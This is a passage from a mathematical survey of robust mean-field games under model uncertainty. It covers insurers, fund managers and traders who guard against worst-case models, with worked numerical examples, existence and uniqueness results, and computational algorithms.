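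They seem to have reported the effect of concern with relative performance the wrong way round. In their introduction, they write that all insurers buy more reinsurance and hold more cash when some become more averse to risk or ambiguity, or more concerned with relative performance. This agrees with the formulas for aversion to risk and ambiguity, but the formulas imply the opposite for relative performance. Raising the first insurer's θ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases her rival's investment in the stock by about a third. A higher θ also leads insurers to keep more of their claims, until they keep them all.

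Evidence on actual firms is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite work by Chang (2023) suggesting that more competitive insurers take less risk, whereas in these models a stronger concern with rivals leads to more risk-taking. Evans and colleagues find that mutual fund managers judged against peers hold portfolios that differ more from the market index than those of managers judged against the index. Funds judged against peers could still be herding, since they can move away from the index together, but this finding is not direct evidence that they do.

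### Mean and variance

*Robust Mean-Variance Stochastic Differential Reinsurance and Investment Games Under Volatility Risk* (Guan, Liang and Xia, 2024), by the same three researchers, solves a version in which each insurer maximises the mean of her relative wealth minus a multiple of its variance. The weight on the entropy penalty is constant, which works here because the objective is an amount of money. If volatility were constant and cash paid no interest, the funds in the earlier example would again hold $50 million each at θ = 0.5 and ψ = 2.

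The variance creates a different problem, because mean-variance plans are not dynamically consistent even when the model is not in doubt. Guan and colleagues therefore look for a strategy that each insurer would have no reason to abandon, even briefly, if she returned to it afterwards. This puts her in equilibrium with her own future selves as well as with her peers.

The investment rule has the same four parts, but the hedges now depend on two linked equations that must be solved numerically. Guan and colleagues guarantee a solution only for short enough horizons. In their examples, the herd effect appears again, and risk aversion and ambiguity aversion affect the insurers' strategies in similar ways.

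### Funds that learn

*Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game* (2023) studies the Bayesian counterpart, in which investors do not know a stock's dynamics, infer what they can from its price, and compare their results with one another's.

The substitution used for identical funds shows how competition affects learning when utility is exponential. If all managers share a prior and see the same prices, each wants a position relative to its peers equal to the position a lone Bayesian would hold, so in equilibrium every fund holds 1/(1 − θ) times that amount. At θ = 0.5, news that would lead a lone investor to sell $5 million of stock leads each fund to sell $10 million. Competition therefore magnifies the reaction of Bayesian funds to news, including news that turns out to be misleading.

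## Whether the crowd follows the reference model or the worst case

A fund manager whose clients compare her with other funds has to forecast how those funds will do. If she is ambiguity-averse, she chooses her own holdings as though the worst-case model were true, but it isn't obvious that she should use the same model to predict everyone else. The question arises here because a fund's wealth depends on returns, so the crowd's average wealth changes with the model. It did not arise in the liquidation game, where the average inventory was the same under every model.

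Suppose the identical funds again have $100 million each and the same risk aversion, returns and volatility, but each now owns a different stock, and the stocks' random movements are independent. At ψ = 2, each manager holds $25 million of stock and plans for a return of 3% instead of 5%. Without interest on cash, the average fund after ten years has $112.5 million under the reference model P and $107.5 million under the worst-case model Q. If a manager uses Q for herself and P for the others, she expects to finish $5 million behind funds that are like hers.

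With exponential utility, this gap makes her more pessimistic but does not change her holdings, because the average is only a fixed amount subtracted from her score. With power utility, it does change them. If her utility depends on her wealth minus half the average, for example, she keeps half of the average she expects in cash, so that her wealth cannot fall below that amount, and puts a quarter of the rest in stock. In equilibrium she holds $11.7 million of stock if she computes the average under P and $12.0 million if she computes it under Q, because the average is lower under Q and she sets aside less cash. The difference is small here but can be very large in other games.

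### One law for the player and the crowd

Delarue and Lavigne use the worst-case law for both. In their game, Nature gives each possible path of a player's noise a weight q, and pays an entropy penalty for weights that differ from one. An equilibrium then takes three steps:

1. Guess the distribution μ of the players' final states, such as their wealth.
2. Solve the contest between one player and Nature with μ fixed. This gives the player's strategy and Nature's weights.
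3. Apply those weights to the player's possible final states. The guess is an equilibrium if the reweighted distribution is μ.

(In the general version the weights need not average one, which works like letting Nature choose a discount rate as well.)

They also consider the classical third step, which takes the distribution under P, and call the result "inconsistent". Such a player plans for the worst case in her own noise but expects the population to follow the reference model, although it consists of players just like her. In the example, she would distrust the 5% estimate for her own stock but trust the same estimate for all the others.

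This choice also separates ambiguity aversion from risk aversion. By the entropy formula, a player with an entropy penalty who faces a given crowd behaves exactly like a risk-averse player who trusts P. But the risk-averse player has no reason to expect the crowd to follow anything other than P, so the two kinds of player can end up in different equilibria once the crowd's behaviour feeds back into each player's problem.

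### Is a worst case a forecast?

The argument for having the crowd follow the reference model P is that a worst-case model is a tool for choosing a robust strategy. A manager can plan for a return of 3% without expecting it. To predict what other people will do, she should use her best single model, which is P by definition.

This argument gets stronger as the crowd grows, because a model that is a reasonable worry about one fund becomes very implausible as a forecast for a thousand. Over ten years, lowering one stock's return by two points has a relative entropy of 0.05, but doing the same to 1,000 independent stocks has a relative entropy of 50. Under P, the average wealth of 1,000 funds has a standard deviation of $0.5 million, so an average of $107.5 million would be ten standard deviations below its expected value.

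It is also unclear whose worst case to use, because no single Q described the fears of both the buyers and the sellers in the balanced crowd. Delarue and Lavigne avoid this difficulty because their players are statistically identical.

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* takes the opposing view for games in discrete time. It treats the true law of motion as an objective fact that nobody knows, and criticises an earlier model by Langner and colleagues in which that law is part of the equilibrium. Each player guards against her own worst case, and nobody has to agree that it is true. She works out how the whole population would move under each law she considers possible, rather than assuming that the crowd follows a reference model. The population's path is therefore uncertain, and her strategy has to respond to the population she observes.

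The better answer seems to depend on where the 5% came from. If the managers estimated 1,000 returns separately, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the average fund will end up close to $112.5 million, even though each manager is right to worry about her own stock. If all the estimates are based on the same history or the same theory, they may all be two points too high. In that case, a manager who trusts P for her rivals is making the mistake that Delarue and Lavigne describe.

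### Why an equilibrium exists

Delarue and Lavigne prove in their companion paper that, for a fixed guess μ, the contest between the player and Nature has exactly one solution. The player's cost is convex in her strategy and Nature's reward is concave in the weights, so each side has only one best response. Each guess μ therefore leads to one reweighted distribution, Φ(μ), and an equilibrium is a guess for which Φ(μ) = μ.

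A fixed point exists by Schauder's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has one. The entropy that Nature uses and the average size of the players' final states under Nature's weights both stay below bounds that are the same for every guess. The values of the map Φ therefore stay in a compact set of distributions. The earlier game, where everyone's best choice was 10 plus the average, had no such bound and no equilibrium.

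Continuity is harder to prove, because a small change in the guess must not make Nature switch to very different weights. Delarue and Lavigne first show that nearby guesses lead to nearby strategies and nearby distortions of the drift. They then apply Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between the probabilities that two models with relative entropy H assign to any event by √(H/2). For example, the drift of minus 10 cents a day, which had an entropy of 0.005, can change the probability of an event on that day by at most 5 percentage points.

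### Why there may be several

Schauder's theorem does not limit the number of equilibria, and taking the crowd's distribution under Nature's measure can create extra ones. Suppose that each of many funds has an independent 5% chance of having to sell its stock in a hurry. A hurried sale costs $6 million times the share of other funds that are also selling. The managers can do nothing about it, and ψ is one per million dollars. Nature multiplies the odds of a hurried sale by exp(ψ × cost).

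| Law used for the other funds | Share of others she expects to sell | Probability she plans for herself | What she would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 6.6% | $17,000 |
| Worst case, first equilibrium | 8% | 8% | $29,000 |
| Worst case, second equilibrium | 47% | 47% | $590,000 |
| Worst case, third equilibrium | 93% | 93% | $2.7 million |

In the third equilibrium, a manager thinks a hurried sale would be ruinous because nearly everyone else would be selling. Nature therefore raises the probability of such a sale, and because the same law applies to the others, nearly all of them do sell in her calculation. But if P is right, only 5% of the funds will have to sell, whichever equilibrium the managers have in mind. Unless something rules out the extra equilibria, this self-supporting fear seems to me a more serious objection to Delarue and Lavigne's condition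 than the one about forecasts.

They give a condition that does. Let g(x, m) be the cost of ending in state x when the population's distribution is m. Lasry and Lions' usual condition for uniqueness is that, for any two distributions m and m′,

∫ (g(x, m) − g(x, m′)) d(m − m′)(x) ≥ 0.

The condition holds when players dislike crowds, meaning that a state costs more when more players are in it. The hurried sales satisfy it, since the integral is 6(p − p′)² for two shares p and p′ of selling funds. In an ordinary game this dislike spreads the players out. But Nature moves probability towards costly states, and if crowding makes those states costlier still, it has a reason to move even more there.

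Delarue and Lavigne therefore reverse the sign and require the integral to be zero or negative. If a hurried sale cost $6 million times the share of funds that are *not* selling, perhaps because a central bank helps when many funds are in trouble, the only equilibrium would be at 51%.

The reversed condition deals with Nature's weights. The players' own moves need a second condition, displacement monotonicity, under which the cost of moving a little further rises, on average, for players who have already moved further. Delarue and Lavigne combine the two conditions in a single inequality and say they don't know whether satisfying each separately would be enough. The combined inequality holds, for example, when a player's cost is ½(x − λμ̄)², where μ̄ is the population's average and λ is between 0 and 1. This player wants to be near a fraction of the average, a degree of conformity that the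 usual condition rules out for any positive λ.

In ordinary games a short horizon often guarantees uniqueness by itself, because players have little time to move and so little influence on one another. Delarue and Lavigne argue that a short horizon is not enough here. Unlike the bound on the players' own moves, their bound on how far Nature's weights can change the population does not shrink with the horizon. The argument is informal, and it shows only that the usual proof fails, not that short games have several equilibria. Weak enough interaction between players would still guarantee uniqueness.

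### An investor in the robust game

The paper's financial example is an investor who pays a cost that grows with the square of the amount she holds in each stock. The paper calls this a trading cost, though it applies to her position and not to changes in it. Her result depends on X − λμ̄, where X is her final wealth and μ̄ is the average wealth of all investors under Nature's measure. The paper writes the problem as a minimisation, so its X has to be read as a loss. The coefficient on relative entropy is 1/ψ. A higher coefficient makes her bolder, although the paper calls it her level of risk aversion.

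The companion paper solves the version without competitors. With one stock, constant returns and volatility, and a holding cost of ½κπ² a year, the solution reduces to

π = m/(κ + ψσ²).

Doubt therefore acts like a higher holding cost. If wealth is in units of $100 million, κ = 0.12 and ψ = 2, she holds $25 million, which costs her $375,000 a year. Adding competitors doesn't change her holdings if her payoff is the linear X − λμ̄, so the law of the crowd affects them only if her payoff is curved.

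When returns and volatility vary randomly, the companion paper still proves that a unique solution exists, but it cannot show that the exponential average in the entropy formula is finite. It therefore cannot confirm that this investor is equivalent to a risk-averse one.

The investor with competitors does not quite fit the existence theorem either. The theorem requires costs that stay within limits however the population is distributed, and that change little when the distribution changes little. Average wealth has neither property, since a tiny fraction of investors with enormous fortunes can move it by any amount. Capping each investor's wealth at some high level before taking the average would remove the problem.

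### A finite number of players

If 1,000 funds each have a 5% chance of a hurried sale under the reference model, about 50 will sell. In the first worst-case equilibrium in the table, about 77 sell. Under the reference model, the ordinary law of large numbers implies that the share of funds that sell approaches 5% as their number grows, so a mean-field game that assumes 8% sell needs a different argument to connect it to games with finitely many funds.

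Delarue and Lavigne give two ways to get the worst-case count of sellers. In the first, Nature reweights all the players' noises at once by multiplying their separate weights together. Under this new law, each fund sells with probability 7.7%, and an ordinary head count gives 77. In the second, the law stays at P, but each fund counts according to its weight. Each seller has a weight of about 1.54, so 50 sellers count as 77.

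If Nature's weights stay fixed, the mean-field strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and ε goes to zero as the number of players grows. Changes in Nature's weights are harder to handle, because with many players they can link noises that were independent, for instance by making all the funds sell on the same day. The two ways of counting agree in a large crowd as long as each player's weights and strategy depend only on her own noise, but the worst-case weights might also depend on other players' noise.

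Delarue and Lavigne therefore give Nature a substitute reward based on the weighted count. They prove that Nature then gains little per player by changing one player's weights. This result is weak because such a change can alter the total reward by only a limited amount, however many players there are. They prove a much stronger result for games that derive from a suitable concave potential: Nature gains little per player even by changing everyone's weights together. They consider the passage from finite games to the mean-field game still open in general.

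### A disturbance that everyone shares

In Delarue and Lavigne's game, the players' noises are independent, and Nature distorts each of them separately. Huang and Huang instead add one unknown function of time, f, to the drift of every player's state. They have in mind taxes, subsidies and interest rates, which affect all players at once. Player i's state follows

dx_i = (Ax_i + Bu_i + Gx̄ + f) dt + D dW_i,

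where u_i is her action, x̄ is the average state and W_i is her own noise. She pays for large actions and for being far from Γx̄ + η, a target that depends on the average. Nature chooses f to raise her cost, and pays |f|²/γ. A larger γ makes the disturbance cheaper and the player more cautious, so γ plays the role of ψ here.

Nature must choose f in advance, as it did the path representing parameter uncertainty in the single large investor's sale. Huang and Huang explain that a player would be "excessively pessimistic" to assume that something affecting the whole population responds to her private noise.

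Averaging the equation over N players turns the noises into (D/N) ΣW_i, whose variance is proportional to 1/N, but leaves f unchanged. In the example of the funds, the random part of one fund's final wealth has a standard deviation of $15.8 million. For the average of 10,000 funds, this falls to $0.16 million, but an error of two percentage points in every stock's return still lowers the average by $5 million.

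Huang and Huang's penalty on Nature stays the same as players are added, so the same calculation shows that it is not relative entropy for the whole population. One player's path gives little information about a small f, but a thousand paths together would give a thousand times as much, and the entropy would grow with the number of players. A fixed penalty suits a disturbance that nobody can measure until the game has started.

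A shared disturbance also changes which law the crowd follows. Each player takes the others' average action as given, but not their average state. When she considers a possible f, she works out how it would change the others' states as well as her own, so her worst case for the crowd always matches her worst case for herself. Equilibrium requires only that the average action be the one everyone assumed.

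Players who start from different states may fear different disturbances and so forecast different paths for the same population. Their actions can still be consistent with one another even if none of them is right about f.

Huang and Huang prove that these strategies form a robust ε-Nash equilibrium. If one player deviates and recalculates her worst case, she can lower her worst-case cost by at most an amount of order 1/√N, where N is the number of players, plus a term for the gap between the average starting state and its limit.

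The result requires conditions that keep the disturbance from growing too large. In one example, the average state grows on its own at a rate of 0.75, and Nature's problem is well behaved only for horizons shorter than about 2.75. In another, the average state shrinks at a rate of 0.25, and the problem is well behaved for any horizon.

If Γ is 1 and there is no final cost, a player cares only about her distance from the average (plus a constant). A shared disturbance moves her and the average equally, so Nature gains nothing by using it, and the player's worst case is f = 0. Her behaviour is therefore the same however much she doubts the model of interest rates.

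Fund managers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose again that the funds own different stocks with independent noise, but that Nature must now lower all the expected returns by the same amount, at the price it paid before for lowering one. With exponential utility and a weight θ on the average wealth of the other funds, each manager holds

π = m/(σ²(γ + ψ(1 − θ))),

where γ is risk aversion again. At θ = 0.5 and ψ = 2, this is $31 million, compared with $25 million when she doubts only her own stock. As θ approaches 1, it approaches the $42 million she would hold with no doubts at all. Her own noise still worries her, because it can put her behind the others, but an error that everyone shares mostly cannot.

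## Robust games in discrete time and how to compute them

Most of the robust games so far have a formula for their equilibrium, because the price follows a Brownian motion and costs are quadratic. Many trading decisions don't fit these assumptions. For example, a limit order either fills or doesn't, and a trader may doubt her estimate of how often it fills more than she doubts the drift. Games in discrete time can describe such decisions, and although they rarely have formulas for their equilibria, a computer can solve them.

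In each round of a discrete-time robust mean-field game, a player is in one of finitely many states, such as "holding" or "sold", and picks one of finitely many actions. The population's distribution over the states in round t is μ_t. If the player takes action a in state s, Nature picks the probabilities of her next state s′ from a set P(s, a, μ_t), and she receives a reward r(s, a, s′, μ_t). In an ordinary mean-field game, the set contains only one list of probabilities. In the robust game, Nature can pick any list in the set without penalty but none outside it, so the player is a maxmin trader.

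For a given population path, the player's value satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V_t(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a, μ_t) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′, μ_t) + V_{t+1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Nature chooses separately for each state, action and round, which makes the set of models rectangular. The player therefore has no reason to abandon her plan as long as the population follows the path she expects.

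### A sale in two rounds

Suppose every trader has two rounds to sell a block of 1,000 shares. A market order sells the block at once for $40 less than its value at the midprice. A limit order earns $20 if it fills. The reference probability of a fill is 0.6, but a trader considers anything from 0.4 to 0.8 possible. A block still unsold after the second round costs her $200 times the fraction of traders who also have an unsold block.

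She first guesses that half of the traders will be left with a block, so an unsold block costs $100. Working backward:

1. In the second round, a limit order is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) if it fills with probability p. Nature picks p = 0.4, which gives −$52. A market order is worth −$40, so she uses a market order. If she trusted the reference model, she would value the limit order at −$28 and use that instead.
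2. In the first round, failing to sell now costs $40. A limit order is worth 20p − 40(1 − p), which is −$16 at p = 0.4, so she starts with a limit order.

If everyone follows this plan, nobody is left with a block, so the guess of one half was wrong. If she guesses zero, an unsold block costs nothing, and everyone uses limit orders in both rounds. At p = 0.4 this leaves 36% of traders with a block. With a guess of 36%, an unsold block costs $72 and a limit order in the second round is worth −$35.20. This is still better than −$40, so everyone again uses limit orders and 36% are left with a block, which matches the guess.

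### A path that may not come true

Langner, Neufeld and Park (2024), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games under Model Uncertainty*, define an equilibrium as a population path, a policy that is optimal against that path, and a worst-case transition law that, together with the policy, generates the path. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if the sets P are convex and closed and change smoothly with the population.

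Their main financial example is a two-round game in an illiquid market. Each trader holds one unit of an asset or none, and 10% hold it at the start. Ending a round with the asset earns 1,000 minus 2,000 times the share of traders who held it when the round began, so it is profitable only if fewer than half did. Trying to buy or sell costs 50, and attempts fail more often when more traders hold the asset. A trader who does nothing may still lose the asset, for instance to a margin call. Nature can shift every probability by up to λ.

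Langner and colleagues find that without ambiguity, traders rush in during the first round and then try to get out of a crowded market. They also report that a trader's worst-case value falls as λ grows. Solving the game with their published parameters gives a different pattern:

| λ | Share holding after the first round | Worst-case value to a trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 134 |
| 1/4 | 69% | 236 |
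| 1/3 | 60% | 273 |
| 1/2 | 44% | 316 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

If the crowd's path were fixed, a larger λ could only lower the value. But this equilibrium also applies Nature's law to the crowd, which is a debatable choice. Nature therefore blocks rivals' purchases along with the trader's own, so the trader faces a less crowded market in the second round. The value falls to zero only when λ is so large that Nature can stop every purchase.

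The trader may be counting on a benefit she won't get. If λ is 1/2 but the reference model is right, everyone still tries to buy, and 94% hold the asset after the first round instead of 44%. Under the equilibrium plan, holders do nothing in the second round, because the asset earns 126 when 44% hold it. When 94% hold it, the asset loses 874, and trying to sell would save a holder about 76 on average. The plan can't adjust to the higher share of holders because it depends only on the round and the trader's own state.

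### Strategies that respond to the crowd

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* removes this weakness by letting a strategy depend on the distribution the player observes. In each round, nature picks one law for everyone, which governs how both the player and the crowd move.

The paper shows with a one-round example that the two notions of equilibrium differ. At the start, 30% of players are in state 2, which they cannot leave. The others start in state 1 and choose an effort u between 0 and 1. Each then moves to state 2 with a probability that may differ from u by up to 0.2. Effort gives an immediate reward of 0.3u − ½u², and a player who is still in state 1 at the end also gets a bonus that grows with the share of players in state 2. Her expected payoff is therefore lowest when her own probability of moving is as high as possible and the others' probability is as low as possible.

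Under Langner and colleagues' definition, the final share of players in state 2 stays at 55% while Nature chooses, so Nature can only hurt a player by pushing her out of that state. Players protect their bonus by choosing a low effort, 0.16. But if the same law governs everybody's moves, Nature hurts her more by stopping the crowd from moving into state 2, which keeps the share at 30% and the bonus small. She then has less to protect. If she alone raises her effort to 0.26, her worst-case payoff rises about 6%, from 0.0760 to 0.0807.

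This test uses the paper's criterion, and Langner and colleagues' players make no mistake by their own criterion. In a November 2026 revision, they describe the difference as one of formulation, since classical mean-field games also fix the population path before the player optimises. Their approach is reasonable if players cannot observe the crowd, but players who can, for example through published trading volume, lose useful information by ignoring it.

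When traders respond to the crowd, their best order can change abruptly. In the two-round sale, the best order in the second round switches from a limit order to a market order when the expected share of unsold blocks passes 40%. Such jumps are one reason the paper cannot prove in general that a mean-field equilibrium exists. It does prove that every game with finitely many players has an equilibrium. If these finite-player equilibria converge uniformly to a continuous strategy as the population grows, that strategy is a mean-field equilibrium.

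The paper also solves one infinite-horizon game completely. It has the same states but no final bonus, and the payoff from effort u is uv − ½u², where v is the current share of players in state 2. In equilibrium, every player chooses u = v. If v starts at 30% and the probabilities may again be off by 0.2, the share after one round is 37% in the worst case, 51% under the reference model and 65% in the best case. If v starts at 20% or less, nobody ever moves in the worst case.

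The solution needs a particular discount factor, here about 0.45, so a reward in the next round counts for less than half as much as one now. The game is also unusually simple. A player's rewards do not depend on her own state and she cannot influence the crowd, so she maximises her reward in the current round, and her strategy would be the same without ambiguity.

### Three results compared

Wang studies a stationary equilibrium, in which individual players keep moving but the population's distribution no longer changes. The three approaches compare as follows:

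| | Langner and colleagues | *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed number of rounds | Infinite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
| Equilibrium | Path, policy and worst-case law | Strategy | Constant distribution, policy and worst-case law |
| Actions depend on | Own state and the round | Own state and the observed distribution | Own state |
| Existence for an infinite crowd | Yes | Open in general | Yes |
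| ε-Nash in a large finite crowd | If Nature's finite-game laws approach the mean-field law | If the strategy is continuous | If a deviating player faces nearly the mean-field law |

The conditions in the last row are needed because Nature can use other players against a single trader. In the two-round sale this makes no difference, as missed orders both leave her with a block and raise its cost. But if an unsold block cost more when fewer others were left with one, Nature would want her orders to miss and the others' orders to fill. If everyone used limit orders, a mean-field equilibrium would apply her worst-case law to the crowd, which implies that 64% of traders would finish. In Wang's finite game, Nature can treat each player separately and could make 96% finish.

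Wang proves by counterexample that adding traders need not close this gap, since a player's possible gain from deviating can stay above a fixed positive amount however many players there are. Langner and colleagues check their condition in a model of banks that invest in risk management. Each bank is more likely to have healthy loans when more banks have them, so the lowest permitted probability is the worst for every bank at once. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* avoids this mismatch because Nature moves the crowd in both the finite and the infinite game.

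Under a stronger condition, Wang gives an explicit bound. If N players use the mean-field policy, none can gain more than

ε = 2(2R + L)C / ((1 − β)²√N)

by deviating, where β is the discount factor, R is the largest reward in a round, L measures how strongly rewards depend on the distribution, and C measures how far the finite game differs from the infinite one. For illustration, let R, L and C all be 1 and β be 0.95. Then ε is 2,400/√N. With 1,000 players it is about 76, although nobody can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is useless. It takes 5.76 million players to bring it down to 1. The bound tells us how fast the approximation improves, but it is far too loose to show that the approximation is good for a real market.

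### Computing the equilibrium

Langner and colleagues' algorithm repeats the steps of the two-round sale. It solves backward against a guessed population path, moves the population forward under the worst-case law, and uses the resulting path as the next guess. The iteration may not converge. In their illiquid market with λ = 0, if the guess is that 93.7% will hold the asset after the first round, the second round looks so bad that the initial holders stop paying 50 to be sure of keeping the asset, and the share falls to 91.7%. If the guess is 91.7%, they pay again and the share returns to 93.7%. The equilibrium share is 92.5%, where the initial holders are indifferent between paying and not paying, and about 39% of them pay.

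Wang's algorithm for the stationary game moves only part of the way to each new guess:

1. Guess the population's distribution μ.
2. Start with any values v(s) and apply the robust Bellman equation repeatedly, with βv(s′) in place of V_{t+1}(s′), until the values hardly change. Each application shrinks the error at least by the factor β.
3. In each state, pick the best action. For each state and action, pick the worst transition probabilities in the set.
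4. Move the population one round forward under these choices, and call the result F(μ).
5. Replace μ by (1 − α)μ + αF(μ), where α is a step size between 0 and 1.
6. Return to step 2 unless μ has hardly changed.

The work in each pass does not grow with the number of players, even though 100 players with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint choices in every round.

Wang proves convergence if ρ, the sum of two numbers, is below 1. The first measures how much a player's current state matters a round later, and the second measures how strongly a change in the crowd affects how players move. Each pass then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − α(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and α = 1, eight passes reduce the distance from its largest possible value, 2, to less than 0.01.

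The condition fails when a small change in the crowd makes players switch actions, as the holders in the illiquid market do. Even then, a small step size of α = 0.1 shrinks the swings from two percentage points to about 0.1, although it does not stop them.

Wang's second version of the algorithm replaces the switch with a gradual change. A player chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the action's worst-case value. With two actions and β = 0.95, she loses at most about 14τ compared with always taking the best action. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes her response more abrupt, so the convergence condition is harder to satisfy.

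### What Nature may choose from

The sets in these papers usually contain every distribution within some distance of the reference model. For the two-round sale, the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 is a total variation set, which limits how much probability Nature can move, here 0.2. If "holding" and "sold" are one step apart, the interval is also a Wasserstein set, which limits the probability moved times the distance it moves. A relative entropy set that just reaches 0.4 has a radius of 0.081 and runs from 0.40 to 0.79, so the choice among the three kinds of set hardly matters when there are two likely outcomes.

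It matters a good deal for rare disasters. The table applies the same three radii to a disaster that lies four steps from the normal outcome:

| Set | Worst-case probability if the reference is 1% | Worst-case probability if the reference is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 21% | 20% |
| Relative entropy | 7% | 0% |
| Wasserstein | 6% | 5% |

A trader who uses total variation treats a shift of probability to a distant state the same as a shift to a nearby one, so she may end up preparing mostly for disasters. With relative entropy, she ignores outcomes the reference model rules out, which is dangerous if that model comes from a short history without a crash. The Wasserstein set avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the distance between states.

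The choice of set also affects computing time, because the computer has to solve Nature's problem for every state and action in every pass. For total variation, it sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst. For relative entropy, the entropy formula reduces the problem to a search for one number, the ψ at which the worst-case model lies on the edge of the set. A Wasserstein set generally requires solving a linear program for the amount of probability to move between each pair of states, which means a million variables when there are 1,000 states.

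Wang's convergence guarantee is weaker for total variation and Wasserstein sets, because Nature's choice can jump when the crowd changes slightly. It ensures convergence only to within some distance of the equilibrium. For total variation, this distance is 4δ/(1 − ρ), where δ is the amount of probability Nature can move. At δ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 it is 1.6, while the largest possible distance between two distributions is 2. In the two-round sale, Nature always picks the low end of the interval, so these jumps never happen.

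### The experiments and real trading

Wang's experiments take place on a ring. A player stays where she is or tries to move one place clockwise, and sometimes slips. She earns a reward for reaching a goal, minus penalties for her action and for crowding at the place she reaches. In the reference model, players also jump to a random place with a fixed probability η, which helps to satisfy the convergence condition.

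In the first experiment, Wang computes the robust policy for one radius and the ordinary policy for the reference model, then calculates the worst-case value of each over a range of radii. For both total variation and relative entropy sets, the ordinary policy loses much more value as the radius grows. This test favours the robust policy, which was built to maximise worst-case value. A harder test would use transition probabilities from data. In the second experiment, Wang varies the number of players and finds that quadrupling this number halves a player's possible gain from deviating, which matches the rate in Wang's bound.

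Langner and colleagues use Wasserstein sets in the illiquid market and in a model of a concert crowd. In the crowd model, people choose among five positions over two rounds, and they want to be near the centre but dislike crowding. Without ambiguity, most are at the centre after one round. With a large λ, Nature pushes almost everyone to the two ends in equilibrium.

These results are still far from trading. Neither set of experiments includes a market price that moves at random. In the theorems, players move independently once Nature has chosen a law, but a price change affects every trader at once and would make the population's path random even if everyone knew the model. A stationary equilibrium also doesn't suit a sale with a deadline. In the two-round sale, if traders kept placing orders until they had sold, the only constant distribution would be the one in which everyone had finished.

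Realistic detail would also make the computation much larger. A trader who sells 100,000 shares in lots of 100 has about 1,000 inventory levels. With 100 price levels, that makes 100,000 states, and a general Wasserstein problem has ten billion pairs of states for each state and action. Most of those transitions are impossible within a minute, so a practical program could leave them out. Choosing the radius λ is harder. Langner and colleagues try values from 0 to 1 and do not estimate it from data, yet in their illiquid market it determines whether 92% of traders hold the asset or none do.

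## How much ambiguity aversion is reasonable, and how much people show

Every robust strategy so far depends on a number someone had to choose, such as ψ or the radius of a set of models. An investor with ψ = 2 put 25% of her wealth in a stock, while one with ψ = 0 put in 42%, and the formulas work equally well for both. Statistics can help with the choice by showing which worst cases the data rule out. Experiments and surveys can show how people behave when they don't know the odds.

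### Could the data tell the two models apart?

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose that a decision maker should guard against models that she cannot readily reject using her data. They imagine a statistician who assigns equal prior probability to the reference model P and the worst-case model Q, observes data over a period of length T, and picks the model under which the data are more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the probability that she picks Q when P is true and the probability that she picks P when Q is true. It is 50% if the data do not help her tell the models apart, and it falls towards zero as informative data accumulate.

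For a constant change in the drift, let h be the change divided by σ, and take it to be positive.

1. By Girsanov's theorem, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is hW_T − ½h²T. The statistician picks Q when this is positive, which means W_T > ½hT.
2. If P is true, W_T is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √T. She wrongly picks Q with probability Φ(−½h√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
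3. If Q is true, W_T has mean hT and the same standard deviation. She wrongly picks P when W_T < ½hT, which is again ½h√T standard deviations below the mean.
4. The two chances are equal, so the error rate for either sign of h is Φ(−|h|√T/2).

The investor who holds 25% fears a cut of two percentage points in the return of a stock with a volatility of 20%, so |h| is 0.1. The error rate is 44% after 10 years of prices and 36% after 50. Reducing it to 10% would take about 660 years of prices.

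One can also choose an error rate and find the ψ that produces it. For this investor, |h| = 0.25ψ/(3 + ψ), where 0.25 is the stock's Sharpe ratio and 3 is her risk aversion.

| Error rate | With 10 years of data | With 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | ψ = 1.4, holds 28% | ψ = 0.5, holds 36% |
| 40% | ψ = 5.4, holds 15% | ψ = 1.2, holds 30% |
| 30% | No ψ is high enough | ψ = 4.4, holds 17% |
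| 20% | No ψ is high enough | ψ = 60, holds 2% |
| 10% | No ψ is high enough | No ψ is high enough |

The last row is awkward for the method. Anderson and colleagues treat a worst case as hard to detect when the error rate is roughly 10% or more. By that standard every ψ is reasonable for this investor, including one that leaves her with almost no stock. This is because the worst case never lowers the 5% excess return below zero, and even 50 years of prices leave a 19% chance of confusing 5% with zero.

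The method restricts ψ more for the trader with 100,000 shares to sell. If the change in drift follows a fixed path, the error rate is Φ(−√(H/2)), where H is the total relative entropy. With ψ = 0.000008, H is about 0.07 for one day, which gives an error rate of 43%. If the same change were present on each of the last 100 days, the error rate would be only 3%. With ψ = 0.000001, the two figures are 49% and 39%. So the higher ψ is defensible mainly if the trader fears that today is unusual.

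When Nature's distortion depends on what has happened so far, the error rate usually has no simple formula. Anderson and colleagues then use an upper bound, which is ½exp(−h²T/8) for a constant h. The bound is fairly loose. With 200 quarters of data and h = 0.1 per quarter, it is 39%, while the true rate is 24%. (Because h grows with the square root of the time unit, 0.1 per quarter is 0.2 per year, so figures from papers that use different time units need converting.) Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* shows how to compute exact rates for several standard models of consumption with normal errors.

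### Faster data

The formula contains the length of the record but not the number of observations. Suppose a statistician has one year of prices and must decide whether the excess return is 3% or 5%, or whether the volatility is 20% or 21%:

| Prices recorded | Error rate for the return | Error rate for the volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 48% | 45% |
| Daily | 48% | 29% |
| Every minute of the trading day | 48% | Practically zero |

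Anderson and colleagues give this as the reason to concentrate on doubts about the drift.

### Doubt and the reward for holding stocks

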